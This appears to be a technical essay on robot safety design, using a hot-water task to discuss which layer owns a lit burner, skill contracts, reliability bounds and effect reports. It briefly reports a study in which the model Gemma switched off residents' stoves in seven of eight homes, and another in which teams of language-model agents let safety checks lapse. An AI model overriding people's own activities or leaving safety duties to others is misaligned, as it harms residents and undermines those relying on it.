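The simulator paused while the models computed, so delay did not affect these scores. The median computing time before an intervention was 5 seconds for Astra, about 10 for Gemini Robotics ER 2 and 89 for the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. A burst hose in HomeLoop releases 40 litres a minute, or 59 litres in Qwen3.5-9B's median time. A nearly empty pan takes almost four minutes to boil dry, which is enough time even for the slowest model, but only if something prompts the model to check the pan.

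Memory is a more serious problem, because a planner that keeps only a few recent steps can lose track of the burner. Enforcing a standing rule in software helps more than putting it in the prompt. Dong and colleagues describe a test on a Spot robot in which a system called Safety Chip enforced expert-checked rules outside the planner. The robot stayed safe as the number of rules grew, but it did not when the same planner was given the rules in its prompt instead.

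### The executive holds the duty

The executive starts every skill, so it can open an entry for the burner when HEAT begins. It should not wait for HEAT to return, because HEAT might stop halfway with the gas open. An entry could look like this:

```
effect:     front burner lit
owner:      executive
deadline:   2 minutes after the last POUR
closes on:  burner reads "off" for 3 seconds
blocks:     CARRY
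extension:  planner may request one, for a stated time
backup:     automatic cut-off on the hob
```

The entry stays open no matter how short the planner's memory is, and the executive can add it to the planner's prompt at every call. CarryOn has a comparable mechanism for a different purpose. When an observation shows that the robot's record of a scene is out of date, the software notes that an update is due and sends back any plan that omits the update. An executive could likewise send back any plan that goes from POUR to CARRY without BURNER OFF.

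The weakness of this allocation is coverage, since the executive can open an entry only for an effect that somebody listed. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating the safety of robot planners, includes rules for a microwave, an oven, a stove fan and a toaster. The one for the oven is:

G( ON(oven) → F( OFF(oven) ) )

G means "at every step" and F means "at some step from now on", so whenever the oven is on, it must eventually be off. The rule sets no deadline and covers only that oven. A list of appliances would not include water on the floor. If HEAT lights the wrong burner, the executive opens an entry for the intended burner, which is off, but not for the one that is lit.

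The executive also cannot determine from a burner reading whether the person wants a second cup, so the planner needs a way to extend the deadline, but not to delete the entry.

### An independent monitor enforces a limit

An independent monitor has its own sensor and its own means of acting, so it still works if the robot's computer crashes. Japanese gas hobs have such a monitor. *The Gas Fire Temperature Measurement for Detection of an Object's Presence* describes their required safety sensor, which combines a thermocouple to detect the flame with a thermistor to measure the pot's temperature. According to the City of Yokohama, the hobs turn off the burner if the pot overheats, close the gas valve if the flame goes out, and use a timer to turn off a forgotten burner.

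The overheating cut-off suits the hot-water task because it needs no information about the person's plans. A pan of water stays near 100 °C, so a cut-off at 250 °C would not interrupt boiling. (The sensor paper gives 250 °C as the flame temperature, but a gas flame is always hotter than that, so the figure presumably refers to the pot.) However, the cut-off acts only after the pan has boiled dry, so it works better as a backup than as the owner.

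Monitors have the same coverage problem as the executive. None of the three hob functions detects a cloth beside the flame or warns about a hot pan after the gas is off. Yokohama cautions that some hobs have a temperature sensor on only one burner, so the robot may lose the sensor's protection by putting the pan on another.

A monitor on the robot can be very effective against the hazards it is designed to detect. CarryOn's "shield" predicts where the gripper and any object it holds will move, and blocks movements that would bring them too close to an obstacle. The shield cut the fine-tuned VLA's violation rate from 52.6% to 6.1%. But it checks distances, so a burner left on behind the robot does not trigger it. Dong and colleagues describe another system, Code-as-Monitor, which turns a safety condition into code that can halt a skill. It misses failures in which no object visibly moves,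 which might include a flame that keeps burning.

### Four questions for choosing an owner

*How fast does harm develop?* A layer can own an effect only if it can respond before the harm occurs:

T_notice + T_decide + T_act < T_harm

Suppose the robot is still at the hob, checks the burner every 30 seconds, needs 10 seconds to decide and takes 20 seconds to turn the knob. It can respond within one minute, which is soon enough for a pan that boils dry in just under four minutes.

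The layer that owns a lingering effect needs a reading of the effect itself. If no layer has one, the builder must add a sensor or keep the robot where its camera can see the effect.

The choice of owner depends partly on which layer has the information to determine whether the effect is still wanted. For a tap that only FILL uses, the skill has that information. Whether the burner should stay on depends on the request, so the planner must be able to extend the burner's deadline.

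Whether an effect can be undone determines what the robot should do when its information is uncertain. When in doubt, the robot should turn off a gas burner it lit. Turning it off too early means a few minutes of reheating, but leaving it on too long can cause a fire, and in HomeLoop a pan of oil that has ignited keeps burning even after the robot turns off the burner.

Together, the answers give a rule that a builder can apply in order:

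1. If harm could occur before the planner or the executive can respond, give the duty to an automatic device that is fast enough. If there is none, change the task so that the danger does not arise.
2. Otherwise, if only the skill needs the effect and its success test can confirm that the effect has ended, give the duty to the skill.
3. Otherwise, if the effect is on the list and the executive can track it with a sensor or a timer, give the duty to the executive.
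4. Give everything else to the planner.

For the hot-water task, this produces the following assignments:

| Effect | How fast harm develops | What can observe it | Who knows whether it is wanted | Can it be undone? | Owner | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit burner | About 4 to 30 minutes until the pan boils dry | Burner sensor, or a camera at the hob | Planner | The flame can, a fire cannot | Executive | Automatic cut-off on the hob |
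| Open tap | 2.5 minutes until a plugged sink overflows | Camera at the sink | FILL | The flow can, water damage cannot | FILL | Executive, with a one-minute limit |
| Hot pan | At once if someone touches it | Timer started when the gas goes off | Nobody needs the heat after the last pour | It cools, but a burn cannot be undone | Executive | Planner, which warns the person |
| Wet floor | As soon as someone crosses it | Camera pointed at the floor | Nobody wants it | The floor can be dried, a fall cannot be undone | Planner | Executive, which requires a floor check before CARRY |
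| Hot cup | Seconds if a child reaches it | Gripper sensor and camera | The person who asked for it | It cools, but a scald cannot be undone | Executive | Planner, which calls an adult |

The last three effects can hurt someone before any layer responds, so the first step of the rule requires changing the task. The robot leaves the pan at the back of the hob, and the executive treats it as hot for 35 minutes. The robot holds the cup until an adult takes it, instead of putting it on a low table. If it finds water on the floor, it stays beside the puddle and warns people until the floor is dry. The planner owns the puddle because nobody can list in advance where water will splash, and deciding whether to mop, take another route or call for help requires interpreting the scene. People remain at risk until the planner notices the water.

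The burner's backup requires a hob with a shut-off device. The hob in the example has only a plain gas knob, so the builder would have to add a shut-off device or replace the hob.

### When two layers own the same effect

If every layer is responsible for the burner, each can leave the job to another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, observed this in teams of language-model agents writing software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software written by a team of nine agents than for software written by a single agent. Telling every programming agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead helped on three of the five models tested, and adding a written safety specification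 made the improvement more reliable. An executive is ordinary code and will not leave its duty to another layer, but the people who build the planner and the people who build the skills can each assume that the others have dealt with the gas.

Two active owners can also undo each other's actions. Suppose the person asks for a second cup, so the planner leaves the burner on, but the executive turns it off after its own two-minute limit. The planner receives an image with no flame, treats this as a failure of HEAT and relights the burner. The executive turns it off again, and the cycle repeats. If the planner doesn't detect the missing flame, POUR fills the second cup with lukewarm water and still passes its test.

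A lingering effect may also belong to a person. ElMallah and colleagues found that Gemma, an open-weight model, left a resident's cooking alone in the main test house but switched off the stove in seven of eight other homes. If the executive opens an entry only when the robot lights a burner, it can tell the robot's flames from a resident's and ask about any flame without an entry before turning it off.

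A backup should therefore wait until the owner's deadline has passed, unless harm is imminent. It should also take a new reading before it acts. If the planner and the executive both order BURNER OFF, the VLA receives the second order when the knob is already off, and it will probably move anyway.

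## Writing contracts for learned skills

The executive can open an entry for the lit burner only if somebody has recorded that HEAT lights it. The natural place to record this is a skill contract, which lists what a skill assumes when it starts and what it guarantees when it ends. Engineers have developed such contracts over about twenty years to check whether separately built components fit together. The standard checks detect when a skill starts without something it needs, but they miss a burner left on if no later skill needs it off, so a robot builder has to extend the checks.

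### The basic algebra

Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define a contract as a pair:

C = (A, G)

In a contract, *A* is what a component assumes about its surroundings, and *G* is what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. A component satisfies its contract if A ⇒ G ("if *A*, then *G*") is true of everything it does. If HEAT assumes that the pan contains water but FILL has left it empty, HEAT satisfies its contract whatever it does next.

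Refinement is the test for whether one component can take another's place. With ∧ for "and", a contract C refines an older contract C′ if:

(A′ ⇒ A) ∧ ((A ⇒ G) ⇒ (A′ ⇒ G′))

To refine the original, a replacement skill must accept every situation the original accepted and deliver at least as much in each. A HEAT skill that works on any burner and brings water to 95 °C refines one that works only on the front burner and stops at 90 °C. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2023) describes refinement as weakening the assumptions and strengthening the guarantees.

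Composition gives the contract for two components working together. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", it is:

A_both = (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)

G_both = (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

The second line means that each component meets its own guarantees. The first term of the first line requires the surroundings to satisfy both sets of assumptions. The other two terms cover cases in which a component's assumptions held but it still failed to meet its guarantees, which is not the fault of the surroundings. These terms matter because one component often supplies what the other assumes. If HEAT assumes ten camera images a second and the camera software guarantees them, the pair no longer needs to assume that images will arrive.

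Software that composes contracts also removes the variables that only connect the components. In an emergency-braking example by Narter and colleagues, one component sends a speed command, a second determines how the car responds, and a third predicts the distance left to an obstacle. The composed contract covers the obstacle and the predicted distance, but not the speed command or the speed. This keeps the contract readable. But if a builder combines HEAT and POUR into one "make hot water" contract, the burner has to stay on the list of external outputs, because marking it as internal would produce a contract that describes a full cup but not the gas.

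### Skills that run one after the other

Composition applies to components that run together, such as HEAT and the camera software. HEAT and POUR run in sequence, so the builder has to check whether the kitchen that HEAT leaves behind satisfies POUR's assumptions. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for such chains, in which ◇ means "eventually":

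```
A1 => ◇G1        the first component keeps its promise
A2 => ◇G2        the second component keeps its promise
G1 => A2         the first delivers what the second assumes
--------------
A1 => ◇G2        the chain delivers the second's guarantee
```

Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a rover with an obstacle detector, a route planner and a program that picks the shortest route. Applying the rule twice shows that valid camera input eventually leads to a shortest obstacle-free route. They wrote a second version of the rule for systems where the next component uses only part of the previous one's output and other components use the rest. In the kitchen example, however, POUR uses the hot water but nothing uses the lit burner.

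A kitchen also differs from a stream of data because its state persists. POUR needs an empty cup, which HEAT does not supply, but the cup was there from the start. The builder therefore has to carry facts forward. If S is the set of facts that hold after each step, then:

Sₖ = (Sₖ₋₁ minus the facts that skill *k* makes false) plus Gₖ

Skill *k* may start only if Sₖ₋₁ satisfies Aₖ. Under this rule, a fact counts as still true until a contract lists it as changed. This is risky with learned skills because a VLA can knock over a cup even if no contract lists that effect.

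### Contracts for HEAT and POUR

A first version of the two contracts might be:

```
HEAT(pan)
  assumes:     the pan holds 0.5 to 1 litre of water
               the front burner is off, with nothing on or beside it
               the gripper is empty
  guarantees:  the pan stands on the front burner
               the water is at 90 °C or hotter
               the gripper is empty
  time limit:  10 minutes

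POUR(cup)
  assumes:     a pan on the front burner holds at least 0.5 litres
               of water at 90 °C or hotter
               the cup is upright, empty and within reach
               the gripper is empty
  guarantees:  the cup holds 225 to 275 millilitres of hot water
               the pan is back on the front burner, with water in it
               the gripper is empty
  time limit:  1 minute
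```

Several assumptions, such as water in the pan and a clear burner, come from the table of unsafe control actions. A tester can measure whether the numbers are met, which would not be possible with only "hot" and "full". The time limit follows *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026), whose contracts for learned policies contain a time limit and a required probability of success.

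CARRY assumes a full cup, an empty gripper and a dry route, and guarantees that an adult has taken the cup. The builder can now check the chain:

| Skill | What it assumes | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| HEAT | Water in the pan, empty gripper | FILL |
| HEAT | Clear front burner, turned off | The kitchen at the start |
| POUR | Hot water in a pan on the front burner, empty gripper | HEAT |
| POUR | Empty cup | The kitchen at the start |
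| CARRY | Full cup, empty gripper | POUR |
| CARRY | Dry route | The floor check before CARRY |

Every check passes, and the robot leaves the kitchen with the gas on.

HEAT's contract is also misleading because it doesn't list the burner as changed, so the fact "the front burner is off", true at the start, carries forward to the end of the task. Adding "the front burner is lit" to HEAT's guarantees corrects the record, but the chain still passes because no later skill assumes that the burner is off. By the refinement rule, the corrected contract even counts as an improvement, since it guarantees more. The algebra treats everything in *G* as potentially useful to a later component.

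The builder could add "the front burner is off" to CARRY's assumptions, much as PLANEX would have needed it as a precondition. That would fix this one chain, but CARRY would then need an assumption for every burner, tap and appliance that any other skill might leave on, and its developer may never have worked with a gas hob. Nothing would check the burner if the person took the cup in the kitchen, because the plan would have no CARRY step.

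### Adding what a skill leaves running

It is easier to attach the information to the skill that causes the effect. The contract for HEAT gets a third part:

```
  left running:  the front burner is lit
    duty:        turn it off
    owner:       executive
    deadline:    2 minutes after the last POUR
    blocks:      CARRY
    closes on:   burner reads "off" for 3 seconds
```

These are largely the fields of the executive's entry for the burner, so the executive can now create the entry from the contract. (Where the robot stores its open entries is a separate design question.) If D is the set of open clean-up duties after each step, then:

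Dₖ = (Dₖ₋₁ plus the duties that skill *k* opens) minus the duties closed during step *k*

A skill may not start while an open duty in this set blocks it, and the task may not end until the set is empty.

The duty begins when HEAT starts, as the executive's entry does, and it must apply even when HEAT's assumptions are false. If the pan was empty, HEAT can miss its guarantees without violating the formula A ⇒ G, but the flame is just as hot. The "left running" field must therefore stay outside that formula and hold however the skill ends.

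On a second check, the original chain fails at CARRY, which the burner duty blocks. The planner has to insert BURNER OFF, whose contract assumes a fresh reading that the burner is lit. With the hot cup and the hot pan included, the new chain is:

| Step | Duty it opens | Duty it closes | Still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILL | Open tap | Open tap | None |
| HEAT | Lit burner | None | Lit burner |
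| POUR | Hot cup | None | Lit burner, hot cup |
| BURNER OFF | Hot pan | Lit burner | Hot cup, hot pan |
| CARRY | None | Hot cup | Hot pan |
| 35 minutes after the gas goes off | None | Hot pan | None |

The task stays open while the pan cools, although the robot can start another one in the meantime.

Refinement needs a matching condition that a replacement skill may leave running only what the original left running. Without it, a new version of HEAT that lights two burners would count as a valid substitute.

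Another approach is to write "the burner is off" into a contract for the whole task. Narter and colleagues describe an operation called the quotient, which takes a target contract and an existing component and computes what a missing component would have to do. Here it could produce the specification for BURNER OFF. But somebody would have to think of the burner each time they wrote a task contract, and a household planner gets new requests every day, whereas with the extra field the developer of HEAT has to think of it only once.

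### Attaching probabilities to guarantees

The contracts so far treat a guarantee as certain, but nobody can promise certainty for a VLA. In a rover example, Cardoso and colleagues proved properties of the route planner and of the program that chooses the route, but they proposed testing the obstacle detector instead because it might contain a learned component.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such mixed evidence. For each contract it calculates a lower bound *p* on the share of runs that satisfy A ⇒ G, with a confidence *c*. The evidence can be simulated tests, a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. Two contracts combine as follows:

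p_both = p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁ · c₂

Suppose tests show that HEAT satisfies its contract in at least 98% of runs and POUR in at least 97%, each with 99.9% confidence. The pair then satisfies both contracts in at least 95% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. The formula adds the worst-case failure rates, so it is valid even if the two skills tend to fail together, but it requires independent evidence for each skill. The bound falls as the chain gets longer, reaching 70% for ten skills at 97% each.

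The main case study is an automatic braking system that must keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, and the researchers proved that the median is then accurate too. These conditions cover 35% of the simulated situations, so the tool could spend its whole testing budget on the other 65%.

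| Case study | Situations that needed no tests | Bound from testing the whole system for 8 hours | Bound from contracts and 8 hours of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone flying along a wall in wind | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the car, 15 minutes of testing with contracts gave a better bound than eight hours of testing the whole system. If a hob's automatic cut-off covers only one burner, a builder could similarly rely on the manufacturer's guarantee for that burner and spend the test time on the others.

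However, the percentages provide little evidence about learned skills. The camera in the case study, which Vin and colleagues describe as a machine-learning system, is a short program that adds small random errors to the true distance. All the tests ran in simulation, and the result depends on an assumption that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. A bound of 94.59% still allows the car to get too close in about one run in 18.

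The definition of success can also make a skill look more reliable than it is, because a run in which the assumptions are false counts as satisfying the contract. Suppose HEAT's assumptions hold in half of the test runs and HEAT fails in 10% of those. It then satisfies its contract in 95% of all runs. The builder should ask for the success rate among the runs in which the assumptions held, and for the number of such runs.

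### Where the next skill has to start

Both bounds in the formula must refer to the same runs, so the 97% for POUR is valid in the chain only if the testers started POUR from the states in which HEAT leaves the kitchen. If they always placed the pan with its handle towards the robot, and HEAT sometimes leaves the handle against the wall, the true figure could be much lower.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford thesis, states a minimum condition for consecutive skills *i* and *j*:

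E[ Tᵢ(sⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ] > 0

Here Tᵢ is the probability that skill *i*, starting in state sᵢ with the choice aᵢ (a grasp position, for example), ends in state sⱼ. The average covers the possible choices and the states from which each skill can start. The condition means that POUR can start from at least some of the states in which HEAT ends. A contract is stricter, because G ⇒ A requires that POUR can start from every permitted end state of HEAT.

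Agia's planner, STAP, closes this gap by choosing how to perform each step. It uses a learned model to predict the state after each skill, and it looks for the choices that maximize the product of the skills' estimated chances of success:

J = E[ Q₁(s₁, a₁) · Q₂(s₂, a₂) · … · Q_H(s_H, a_H) ]

Each Q is the estimated chance that one skill succeeds from its predicted starting state. Because the Qs are multiplied, one impossible step gives the whole plan a score of zero, whereas a sum would rate nine certain steps and one impossible step as highly as ten steps at 90%. For HEAT and POUR, the planner could choose to put the pan down with its handle facing the robot to help POUR succeed, even though HEAT would succeed either way. These estimates can be much too high in unfamiliar states, so Agia also rejects plans whose estimates are very uncertain. This is a rough learned substitute for a written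 list of assumptions.

Text2Motion, first published in 2023 and included in the thesis, adds a language model that proposes the sequence of skills. It succeeded in 82% of trials on table-top tasks, compared with 13% for earlier methods that used a language model to choose one skill at a time. On the two tasks that mainly tested dependencies between skills, the earlier methods completed 50% to 80% of the steps but never exceeded 20% success. They failed because an early choice, such as where to grip a hook, made a later step impossible. The language models are several generations old and each task had only ten trials, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

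Text2Motion would still leave the burner on, because a lit burner does not lower the estimated success of POUR or CARRY. The planner also cuts off each plan at the first predicted state that satisfies the goal. If the goal is only that the person has the cup, the planner removes a BURNER OFF step placed after CARRY. The builder can prevent this by adding "no open duties" to the goal.

Another solution is to train each skill for the states it will receive. Klukas and Neary define a skill's starting states as all the states in which the preceding skills may finish, and require the skill to reach its goal from any of them. They tested this on simulated teams in three benchmarks, including a chess-like maze where pieces hold down pressure plates to open gates. The trained teams succeeded in every final evaluation. The framework assumes that an agent with nothing to do leaves the environment unchanged.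 The equivalent assumption about a finished skill fails for HEAT, because its flame keeps heating the pan.

### Skills that predict their own effects

A written contract is the same for every run, but a skill can also be trained to predict what it is about to change. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, built skills of this kind, called PACTS. An ordinary learned skill takes an observation *o* and generates a series of movements *x*. A PACTS skill generates two series together:

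(x, z) ~ p(x, z | o)

The second series, *z*, contains a number between 0 and 1 for each predicate at each future moment. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the front burner is lit". The software treats any value above 0.5 as true and passes the results to a conventional planner. The planner checks whether the skill has achieved its listed effects and then plans again from the updated facts.

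To train such a skill, people mark the moments in recorded demonstrations when a predicate changes, and software labels the frames in between. Someone labelling recordings of HEAT could therefore mark the burner as lit even if every recording ends before anyone turns it off.

In one simulated test, the robot had opened a barrier and was moving a block when the barrier closed again. The predicted predicates changed, and the planner ran the opening skill a second time. In a real-world demonstration, a robot trained on recordings of packing four coloured cubes was able to pack just the requested cubes and leave the others.

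*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis, compares PACTS with separate models for movements and predicates. On a two-dimensional pushing task, the best version of PACTS had an average reward of 1.00 and a predicate accuracy of 94%, compared with 0.83 and 79% for the separate models. On two simulated kitchen and coffee-making tasks, the results depended on the training method. In one configuration, PACTS lowered the reward from 0.99 to 0.91 and the accuracy from 88% to 82%. Each reward is an average of only seven runs, so the evidence that joint training improves a skill's movements is weak. PACTS's ability to predict a skill's effects is more useful for writing contracts.

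That ability is limited in the burner case. People write the list of predicates by hand, so the skill can report a lit burner only if someone included that predicate. Quartey points out that the reports "remain predictions rather than independent measurements of action success". The planner also takes its current facts from whichever skill is running, so during CARRY, the value for "the front burner is lit" would come from a model whose camera shows a corridor. A builder can let a prediction open a duty, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary check of the hob, but only a reading of the burner should close the duty.

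### What an incomplete contract can do

Nobody can list every effect of a learned skill or guarantee what a neural network will do, but the most important guarantee for the burner can come from code outside the network. In the braking case study, Vin and colleagues proved that a safety filter always brakes when the measured distance is too short, whatever the ordinary speed controller outputs. In the kitchen, the executive ensures that CARRY does not start while the burner duty is open. The executive is conventional code, so a developer can prove it correct or test it exhaustively. If the VLA fails to turn the knob, the duty stays open, and the robot stays at the hob and calls a person.

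Such proofs are also becoming faster to write. The researchers spent significant time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote those for the similarly complex drone example in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs in the same way.

It is easier for the builder to list what a skill is allowed to change than to list every effect it could have. HEAT is allowed to change the pan, the water in it, the front knob and the front burner. Any other change violates the contract, even one that nobody predicted, such as a knocked-over cup or a scorched cloth. The list is short, but the robot needs a way to check for violations at run time by comparing the kitchen before and after the skill runs.

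Even a partial contract makes updates easier. When a supplier releases a new version of the VLA, the builder can retest the contracts of the skills that use it and keep the evidence for the unchanged parts. Without contracts, any change invalidates the tests of the whole robot.

The greatest danger is that people will read a passed check as proof that the kitchen is safe, when the check covers only the effects listed in the contracts. If FILL splashes water on the floor and its contract doesn't mention splashes, "the route is dry" stays marked as true from the start of the task, and the chain passes unless the robot looks at the floor before CARRY. Contracts can therefore do harm if builders drop a sensor check because they believe the contracts already establish the fact it would test.

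Test results also cannot show that serious failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that HEAT violates its contract in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive runs without a violation. At ten minutes each, these runs take three weeks of continuous testing, and they cover only one kitchen and one version of the model. A robot that heats water twice a day would reach 1,000 runs in less than a year and a half. The safety case for the burner should therefore depend on the reading that closes the duty and on the hob's automatic cut-off, rather than on the success rate of HEAT or BURNER OFF.

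## Making skills report what they changed, not only that they succeeded

A skill contract lists what HEAT should leave running, but not what happened on a particular run, such as whether the VLA lit the front burner or the one behind it. The executive needs that information every time a skill ends. In the basic planner-and-VLA loop, only a stop signal and a new image come back. Several systems from 2026 return more, mainly to make tasks succeed more often.

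### Deciding when a skill has finished

Hu and colleagues measured how often tasks succeeded with each of their three ways of returning control to the planner. Each success rate comes from 1,000 simulated trials:

| Method | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirectly worded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Fixed timer | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

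The time estimate did worst, probably because a VLA's movements vary between attempts, so their duration is hard to predict. The detector's clearest advantage was on indirectly worded tasks, such as putting "the sourest fruit" in a bowl. Its advantage on long tasks is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 58.2% for what should be the same fixed-timer set-up.

To make the detector as accurate as possible, the researchers also gave it information from the simulator that a household robot would not have, such as which objects were touching. The detector had no such information in the real-robot fruit-sorting test, but the better system there differed from the simpler one in several ways besides the detector, so the result does not show how much the detector contributed.

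To test how much the detector's accuracy matters, the researchers randomly corrupted its output in 10%, 30% or 50% of checks. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives ("yes" for an unfinished step) cut performance drastically because the planner moved on too early. False negatives ("no" for a finished step) did only moderate harm because a later check usually gave the right answer.

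These errors were independent, which is unlikely on a real robot. If steam blocks the camera during HEAT, the detector may output "no" at every check while the water boils away. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a real detector's errors may persist this way and keep a skill running for a long time.

The timing of the checks matters too. Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, tested a system that checks for completion only when the gripper or arm state indicates that a pick or place has just ended. When they replaced this trigger with a check every ten seconds, the average score on 12 simulated household tasks fell by 47%, to barely above that of the VLA alone. In one run, the model classified a trash can as picked up because it was in view, although the gripper had not closed. A gripper trigger suits picking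 and placing, but it would not prompt a check if a flame went out after the robot released the knob.

### Pigey's sensor checks

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) describes Pigey, a system that gives its planner much more than a stop signal. The planner is a general-purpose vision-language model that directs two existing skills without retraining them. A conventional grasp-and-motion planner handles rigid objects, and the VLA π0.5 handles soft or awkward ones.

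After every call, Pigey's planner receives an image from the wrist camera, the gripper's position and opening, a list of detected objects, and a flag called `is_grasped`, which comes from the gripper's width sensor. A failed call also returns a code for the type of failure:

- no grasp found
- motion planning failed
- target out of reach
- step budget exhausted

Conventional code works out these facts from the robot's controller and log, so the planner does not have to infer them from an image.

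Pigey treats a grasp as verified only if the width sensor shows that the gripper is holding something and the planner confirms from the wrist image that it is the right object. If a skill returns "success" but the gripper is empty, the software changes the result to a failure. The robot may place an object only after verifying the grasp. If a grasp fails, the robot tries once more and then hands the job to the VLA. The software also rejects any attempt to end the task without a fresh observation, but the planner still judges from that observation whether the task is complete.

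A builder could apply the same rule to HEAT. If a burner sensor reads "off", the executive would record a failure even if the success detector outputs "yes".

On 30 real-robot tasks with five trials each, π0.5 on its own succeeded in 16.7% of trials. TiPToP, the system the grasp planner is based on, succeeded in 48.7% on its own, and Pigey succeeded in 97.3%. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark with altered objects, positions and goals, Pigey raised a VLA's success rate from 12.8% to 53.3%.

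No experiment removes only verification, so its share of the gain is unknown. The closest comparison is simple pick-and-place, where TiPToP succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and Pigey in all 20. TiPToP plans the grasp and placement together and continues to the placement even if the object has slipped. But Pigey could also retry or switch to the VLA, so its four extra successes can't be attributed to verification alone.

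Checking grasps seems to explain only a small part of the overall gain. TiPToP failed 77 of 150 trials. Seven of those failures began with a bad grasp and 65 with an error in reasoning or planning. Fixing all seven would have raised its success rate from 48.7% to 53.3%. This probably understates the value of checking, since the 65 appear to include trials in which an object moved during the task and a new observation could have helped. Pigey failed four times, and in two of those trials its verification had wrongly passed the result.

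For most tasks, a trial counted as a success only if the robot had not displaced any other objects, which a human evaluator judged from the final scene. Pigey's grasp flag and failure codes do not show whether other objects were displaced, so the robot did not have to report the side effects that the experimenters checked for.

### Outcomes between success and failure

HiSTEVE, a system for playing Minecraft that Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *HISTEVE 1.0*, records a third possible outcome besides success and failure. A small detector estimates whether the VLA has finished its current step. Two positive results in a row, or an exhausted time budget, return control to the software layer above the VLA. This handoff does not count as success. The software checks recent images and records "success", "failure" or "interrupted", which means that control returned before the software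 could confirm success or failure. Only confirmed successes count as progress.

A household robot needs this third outcome as well. If the executive stops FILL halfway, the skill has not succeeded, but a report of "failure" indicates only that the robot should try again or move on. In Choe and colleagues' system, a step that exceeds its time limit counts as failed and the robot proceeds to the next one, which would leave the tap running if FILL timed out halfway.

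HiSTEVE's detector wrongly signalled completion for 14.0% of unfinished steps and missed 13.5% of finished ones. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained for this task, had error rates of 20.1% and 23.9%. If errors were independent, the detector would give two false positives in a row about 2% of the time (0.14²). The real figure is probably higher, because two checks close together use similar images.

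With the same VLA, the full system reached its final goal in 25.0% of attempts at long tasks, compared with 10.7% when a fixed timer returned control. The full system also added memory, recovery and replanning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the third outcome.

Other recent methods try to detect a VLA's failures while it runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals, internal features that were unlikely in the training data and disagreement between overlapping parts of successive motion plans, and needs no recordings of failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also looks for failure signals at run time. Such a detector might stop HEAT before the arm knocks over the pan, but it would find no sign of failure when a VLA lights the gas smoothly in a familiar kitchen.

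*EMERGE-Policy* (2026) returns a more detailed message, a failure report that contains the observed evidence, the type of failure, relevant state changes and, where possible, a likely cause. These fields are useful to a planner, but the system produces the report only after it has identified a failure.

### What else changed?

All these methods check whether the robot has carried out the instruction, or is still likely to. If HEAT works as intended, none of them gives the planner a reason to deal with the burner:

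| Method | What it checks | Result when HEAT ends with the gas on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | Whether the time is up | Control returns |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | Whether the robot completed the command | "Yes" |
| Pigey | Whether the grasp worked and the task is complete | No failure code |
| HiSTEVE | Whether the step's completion condition holds | "Success" |
| *VLA-FAIL* | Whether the VLA is behaving unusually | No alarm |
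| *EMERGE-Policy* | What went wrong | No failure report |

A more accurate detector would not help, because "yes" is the correct output. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) tests each complete run against a set of execution constraints as well as its goal. A builder could add "the burner is off" to such a set, but the test would still miss any effect that nobody had listed.

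In simulated tests, success often hides safety problems. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), between 38% and 56% of successful runs on a set of kitchen tasks broke at least one safety rule, for example by disturbing nearby objects or pressing too hard. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the simulation running for five seconds after each success. In one task, an orange dropped onto a plate from too high counts as placed but then rolls away. Across four robot policies, 71% of successful runs were unsafe, and 84% were unsafe on the 30 tasks that concerned the state left at the end.

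Luo and colleagues designed every task to contain a hazard, so these percentages do not estimate how often a robot would leave one in an ordinary home. Five seconds is also too short to detect a pan boiling dry.

A robot needs an account of what a skill changed whether the skill succeeds or fails, but especially when it fails. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that 12.5% of successful episodes with the VLA OpenVLA-OFT were unsafe, compared with 28.8% of failed episodes. For ACT, another learned policy, the figures were 37.5% and 54.4%.

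### The fields of an effect report

An effect report is a skill's account of everything it changed or left running. It needs six fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intended change | Each effect the instruction asked for, marked "yes", "no" or "unknown" |
| Side changes | Every other difference between the scene before and after |
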